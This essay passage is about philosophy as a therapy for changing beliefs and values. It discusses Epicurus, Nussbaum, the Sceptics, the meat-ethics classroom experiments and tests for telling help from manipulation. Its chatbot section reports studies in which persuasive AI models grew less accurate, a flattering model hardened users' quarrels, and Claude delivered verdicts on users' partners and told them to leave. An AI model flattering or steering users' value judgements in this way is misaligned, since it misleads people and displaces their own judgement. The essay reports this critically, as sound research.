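The Greek philosopher Epicurus, who died in 270 BC, designed one of the oldest surviving programmes of this kind. His *Letter to Menoeceus* advises a follower on how to be happy, and much of the advice concerns two fears that Epicurus thought rested on false beliefs.

The first was fear of the gods. Epicurus believed in gods but thought most people had the wrong idea of them. He wrote that a god is immortal and happy, and that people should believe nothing about a god that conflicts with this. His followers took the rule to exclude gods who get angry and punish people, since an angry being is not happy. Epicurus added that the impious person is the one who believes what the crowd says about the gods, not the one who rejects it.

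The second was fear of death. He argued that nothing can be good or bad for someone who is aware of nothing, and that death is the end of all awareness. A person and their death never exist at the same time. He also answered people who accept that being dead won't hurt but find the prospect painful. He thought the distress of expecting something is groundless if it causes no distress when it arrives.

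This is a good argument against the fear of lying in the dark and missing everyone. It works less well for a mother who wants to see her children grow up. She doesn't expect to suffer after her death, but she will lose something she wants, and she can mind that now. Epicurus replied that wise people want the most pleasant life rather than the longest, just as they choose the most pleasant food rather than the largest helping. That may persuade someone who wants more years for their own sake, but the mother wants to be there for the particular years in which her children grow up.

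Epicurus thought it took practice to lose these fears. He told Menoeceus to accustom himself to the thought that death is nothing to us, and to practise these lessons day and night, alone and with a like-minded friend. He also advised him to get used to plain food, so that he would have less to fear from bad luck, and to sort his desires into natural and groundless ones. Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy also relies on repetition. The Tibetan monastics denied the self and still feared losing it, which suggests that Epicurus was right to think a doctrine was not enough.

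Epicurus intended his philosophical treatment to preserve much of what Menoeceus valued. Menoeceus could go on revering the gods, and he would enjoy his mortal life more once he stopped longing for an endless one. He would also keep prudence, honour and justice, because Epicurus thought nobody could live pleasantly without them. And he could go on praising and blaming people, because Epicurus held that some things happen through our own free actions.

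On that last subject, Epicurus wrote that it would be better to accept the myths about the gods than to be a slave to destiny as the natural philosophers conceived it, because the myths at least offer some hope that prayer will work. He thought both beliefs were false and was comparing them by how they make people feel. A reader might then wonder whether he chose his arguments about death because they were sound or because they were soothing.

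### Nussbaum on philosophy as medicine

The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum takes up this worry in *The Therapy of Desire*, her study of the Epicureans, the Sceptics and the Stoics. All three schools compared the philosopher to a doctor. *Comments on Nussbaum* quotes her description of this medical kind of philosophy as an art of "grappling with human misery". To show what the treatment involved, Nussbaum imagines a young woman, Nikidion, who takes her fears and attachments to each school in turn.

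In "Do Not Disturb", his review of Nussbaum's book in the London Review of Books, Bernard Williams explains that she thinks a therapy is philosophical only if it gives an important place to rigorous argument, although the teacher may also use stories and poetry to get the argument across. The Epicureans do fairly well by this standard because they traced people's fears to particular false beliefs and argued against them. Still, Nussbaum criticises them for treating philosophy too much as a mere means to calm.

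The Sceptics did worse, because they sometimes used weak arguments on purpose. They thought that people would find peace by giving up all their beliefs. Sextus Empiricus, who was probably a doctor himself, said that a teacher should use the weakest argument that will remove the pupil's belief, just as a doctor gives the mildest remedy that will cure the patient. Williams objects that a strong drug is dangerous because it may have side effects, whereas a strong argument is simply a sound one, and bad arguments are more likely to do harm. Nikidion might discover the flaw in such an argument years later and lose both her peace of mind and her trust in her teacher.

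Medicine also gives the doctor authority over the patient. According to the Bryn Mawr Classical Review, Nussbaum finds the Epicurean community much more hierarchical than the relationship between a Stoic teacher and pupil, who met more nearly as equals. Admirers of Epicurus dispute her picture of him. But students of either school could defer too much to a teacher, because someone who has just lost a faith may be looking for a new authority to obey. If Hannah began obeying her philosophy teacher instead of God, she would have the same trouble again when she began to doubt the teacher.

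Williams couldn't believe that rigorous philosophy had much to do with curing the misery that people take to priests and doctors, and he wondered how many people had ever believed it. He is probably right about most misery. A valid argument won't do much to comfort someone who is lonely or ill. But when someone despairs because they think only a basic ingredient of the universe could be worth caring about, a questionable belief is causing part of the despair, and it is reasonable to expect that an argument could help with that part.

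### Whether arguments change what people do

In earlier studies, professional ethicists behaved no better than other professors, despite spending their careers on moral arguments. Schwitzgebel, who had run many of those studies, therefore predicted that teaching students about the ethics of eating meat would not detectably change what they bought, while his two co-authors predicted that it would.

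In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) divided 1,332 students at the University of California, Riverside, into two groups. One group read an article by the philosopher James Rachels, who argues that the pleasure of eating meat doesn't justify the suffering of factory-farmed animals. They discussed it for 50 minutes and could watch a video. The other group did the same with an article about giving to charity. The researchers obtained 13,642 campus food receipts for 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share that included meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent in the first group and stayed at 52 per cent in the second. In a questionnaire, 43 per cent of the first group and 29 per cent of the second agreed that eating factory-farmed meat was unethical.

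So Schwitzgebel's prediction was wrong, but the change was modest. Many students bought a little less meat, and the researchers found only one who seemed to have become a vegetarian. When they gave students vouchers for a campus restaurant, 10 per cent of each group chose a meal without meat, though few students used the vouchers.

The experiment also did not show that the argument had caused the change. The teaching assistants who led the discussions of meat were all vegetarians, and more than half the students had watched at least part of the video. Students' opinions were only weakly related to what they bought. According to Scientific American's *Ethics Lesson May Hold outside the Classroom*, Schwitzgebel suspected that rational argument had mattered least, while his co-authors thought it might have played a larger part.

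Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023) tried to separate these influences in a second experiment, reported in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*. They had 730 students read Rachels and discuss him, mostly with teaching assistants who ate meat. Only half the students saw the video, which included footage from factory farms. The share who thought eating meat from factory farms unethical rose from 37 to 54 per cent, and it rose about as much without the video as with it. Among the 113 students whose receipts the researchers had, meat fell from 30 to 21 per cent of purchases for those who saw the video, and from 30 to 25 per cent for those who didn't. It hardly changed among 226 students who had not taken the classes. The smaller fall was only just statistically significant, but it suggests that reading and discussion can have some effect without upsetting pictures.

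Students may have influenced one another too. At the end of each class, they could pledge anonymously to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours. The share who pledged varied from 5 per cent in one class to 79 per cent in another, and in one of them a student had stood up and announced that they would do it.

The effects may not last. Schwitzgebel and his co-authors describe a similar experiment in which economics students attended a class on health and climate change. Meat fell from about 58 to 54 per cent of purchases after the class, then slowly returned to its old level by the end of the year. Faunalytics' *Teen Attitudes And Ethics On Animal Experimentation* reports that a workshop made teenagers more inclined to weigh the harms and benefits of animal experiments, but that the change had partly faded six months later.

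These students had not lost a core value. Most of them presumably disliked cruelty already, and the class may only have reminded them that this applied to what they ate for lunch. Hannah's friend did something similar by reminding her of the neighbour, so the results are relevant to the easier part of Hannah's problem. They are little help in judging whether an argument could settle what she should put in God's place.

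Some therapists work on questions closer to hers. The psychiatrist William Breitbart developed a treatment for people with advanced cancer, drawing on Viktor Frankl's idea that people could find meaning even in suffering they could not avoid. In a trial that Breitbart and colleagues published in 2015, 253 patients attended eight group sessions of either this treatment or ordinary supportive therapy. Those who had discussed where they found meaning improved more in their quality of life and sense of meaning, and became less depressed and hopeless. Both groups had company and a sympathetic listener, so these alone are unlikely to explain the difference. But the patients were facing death rather than revising their picture of the world, and the trial did not test whether their resulting beliefs about meaning were true.

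A method can also work without being fair. In *Educational Presentations Reduce Meat Consumption* (2025), about 20 per cent of the British students who watched a video about the environment or animal farming chose a plant-based dinner, while none of those who watched an unrelated video did. A misleading video might have worked just as well.

### When the helper is a chatbot

A chatbot can answer a person's own objections at any hour and for as long as they like, which few friends can do. In 2024 Thomas Costello and colleagues published experiments in which an AI model talked with about 2,000 Americans about a conspiracy theory each of them believed, and replied to the evidence they found convincing. On average, their belief fell by about a fifth and was still lower two months later. But in 2025 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported that, in political conversations between AI models and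 nearly 77,000 people in Britain, the techniques that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. An AI model's ability to talk people out of a false belief can therefore also be used to talk them into one.

People also ask chatbots for advice about their lives. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) mentions two experiments from 2025. In one, people readily followed an AI model's personal advice, but doing so did not improve their well-being. In the other, people who had talked to a flattering model about a quarrel became less willing to make peace. Hannah might go to such a model in a bitter mood, describe her brother's faults, and come away sure that she had been right to ignore him.

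Sharma and colleagues, two of whom worked at Anthropic, examined 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They wanted to know how often a conversation could lead someone to form false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. To protect users' privacy, they had AI models read and classify the conversations.

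The scale used for value judgements has four levels. At the lowest, the AI helps users clarify their own values and offers several points of view without imposing a judgement. At the second, users sometimes ask for the AI's opinion but still decide for themselves. At the third, the AI regularly decides what is right and wrong, for instance when users ask it whether they are good people. At the highest, users let the AI make all their moral judgements, and may say that they trust only its ethical guidance.

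If Hannah asked whether to speak to her brother, an AI at the lowest level might ask what she misses about him and what she fears would happen if she called. At the higher levels, it might tell her that he is toxic and that she deserves better, and she might accept this and come back the next day for another verdict. Sharma and colleagues found many conversations of the second kind, in which the AI called users' partners manipulative or narcissistic and told users to leave them. Users nearly always asked for these verdicts and rarely argued with them.

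Only between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations reached the highest level of risk for value judgements. But about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and how to live carried at least a moderate risk of one of the three kinds of harm. These figures describe one company's users and its models of late 2025, and other models may do better or worse.

The researchers mostly measured what *could* go wrong, because a single conversation rarely shows what a person values or does next. Some users reported sending partners or relatives messages that the AI had written, then regretting it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found no clear case in that week's conversations of someone taking on a value judgement that was not their own. They warn that this proves little, because they could notice such a case only if the user recognised it and said so before the conversation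 ended, and a user who had fully adopted the AI's values would have no reason to complain.

Users' ratings did not give much warning either. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with at least a moderate risk received more approval than average. Approval was well below average when users showed signs of having acted or judged against their own values, often by saying they regretted it. But people who had come to believe something false still tended to approve. Hannah's gratitude would therefore be weak evidence that a chatbot had helped her.

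The scale assumes that a person has values of their own for the AI to clarify or override. That makes sense for someone who loves her partner and is wondering what to write to him, but less clearly for someone in an ontological crisis, whose values may not yet apply to the world as she now sees it. When an AI asks Hannah what she misses about her brother, it may be helping her discover a value or helping her form one. If reflection is path-dependent, even which question it asks first could affect the values she ends up with.

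A completely neutral helper is probably impossible, and may not be desirable. Hannah's friend was not neutral, because she hoped her question would make Hannah think of the neighbour. Sharma and colleagues were not entirely neutral either, since they left out conversations in which users had malicious aims because they thought an AI should not help with such aims. It matters more whether the helper leaves the person able to see how they are being influenced and to resist it.

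### Telling help from manipulation

One test is whether the person would endorse the method if someone fully explained it to them. Hannah's friend could say, "I asked about your neighbour because I think you still care about her," and the question would be just as effective. Epicurus mostly passes, because he set out his arguments and told Menoeceus to practise them. Sextus's teacher fails, since he could hardly tell Nikidion that he had chosen a bad argument because it was enough to persuade her.

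Whether someone approves of an influence on her values may depend on when she is asked. If Hannah had known a year ago that a conversation might weaken her faith, she would have refused to have it, even if everything her friend said was true. But people can be grateful afterwards for almost anything, including brainwashing that changes what they love. It seems best to ask beforehand whether the person accepts the method, without mentioning the conclusion. Hannah could agree, without knowing whether she will end up keeping the Sabbath, that her friend may tell her relevant facts, raise objections and give her time to think, but may not frighten her, flatter her or keep her awake.

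Another test is whether the same method would work as well for the opposite conclusion. Flattery would, because a flatterer can praise Hannah for forgiving her brother or for standing up to him. The fact that her brother misses her gives her a reason to call him and hardly any reason not to. But a helper can still mislead her with true facts by leaving out the inconvenient ones. In both meat experiments the assigned reading argued for only one side, though Schwitzgebel and colleagues report that the teaching assistants also presented objections in class, as philosophy teachers usually do. Assigning the best defence of eating meat as well would be fairer still.

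People should also be able to change their minds again. Arbital advises anyone who adopts a new theory of what they ought to do to keep checking whether acting on it still seems right to them apart from the theory, and to be ready to abandon it if it has serious problems. Manipulators usually make this harder, for example by cutting people off from friends who disagree. A chatbot can have a similar effect without forbidding anything, if a person stops asking anyone else.

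Finally, a helper can look at how the person handles the next question. Suppose that a month later Hannah's congregation asks her to help at a funeral on a Sabbath. If she has to ask her friend what to do, she may have swapped one authority for another. If she instead thinks about who would be glad of her help and decides for herself, she has learned something she can use without her friend, and she may reach a conclusion her friend dislikes.
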